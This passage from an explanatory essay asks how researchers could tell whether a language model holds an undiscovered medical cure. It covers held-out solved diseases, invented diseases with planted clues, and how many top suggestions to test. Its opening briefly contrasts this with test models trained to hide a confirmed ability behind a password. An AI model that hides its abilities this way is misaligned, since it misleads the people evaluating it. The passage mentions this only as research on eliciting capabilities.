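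These test models also differ from a model that might contain a cure, because each had an ability that its makers had confirmed and that it had been trained not to show. Nobody trains a model to hide a cure for pancreatic cancer. If the facts behind such a cure are in the weights, the model may never have combined them, and there may be no password that would make it do so.

### Looking for a cure without an answer key

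When researchers plant a secret in a model, they know what there is to find and can check whether they have found it. They have no known answer to check against when they look for an undiscovered cure. A probe, a fine-tuned model and a hundred prompts might all point to the same drug, but they could share the same mistake. Only tests in patients could confirm that the drug works, so nobody can certify before those tests that a model contains a cure.

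Nobody can certify that a cure is absent from a model either, because that would mean showing that no reasonable prompt, practical amount of computation or tool could draw it out. The data-processing inequality can rule out some cases, since a model can't distinguish between two drugs if its training data fit both equally well. But applying it requires knowing that no combination of published results separates the right drug from its rivals, which is hard to know without already knowing which drug is right.

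Researchers can still get indirect evidence, most usefully by testing the model on similar diseases whose treatments were discovered after its training ended, though leaks affect this test as they do any test that relies on a training cutoff. Suppose there are 20 such diseases and researchers search for a treatment for each in exactly the same way. If the model finds none, its success rate on diseases of this kind is probably below about 14%. If it finds treatments for 12, the rate is probably between 36% and 81%. Such a range is wide, but far more informative than the model's assessment of itself or its general reputation.

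The score would probably be too optimistic for an unsolved disease, because the test includes only problems that somebody has solved. Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing diseases that had resisted treatment for decades before the discovery. They could also test separately whether the model recalls the main findings about the unsolved disease and whether it can combine such findings when the answer is known. A model that fails these tests even with long thinking is a poor place to look for a cure, although a different prompt might still change the result.

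Researchers could also plant the evidence instead of the answer. They could invent a disease, scatter clues to its treatment through thousands of training documents, and test whether the model can name the treatment. Since they would have written the clues, they would know that the evidence was sufficient, which nobody knows for a real disease. The secret-word experiment did something similar on a small scale.

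Tests on solved diseases can also show how many of a model's top suggestions to test. Suppose the right treatment was among the model's first 100 suggestions for 15 of 20 solved diseases. A laboratory working on a similar unsolved disease would then have reason to test the first 100 suggestions, and a rough idea of when to stop.
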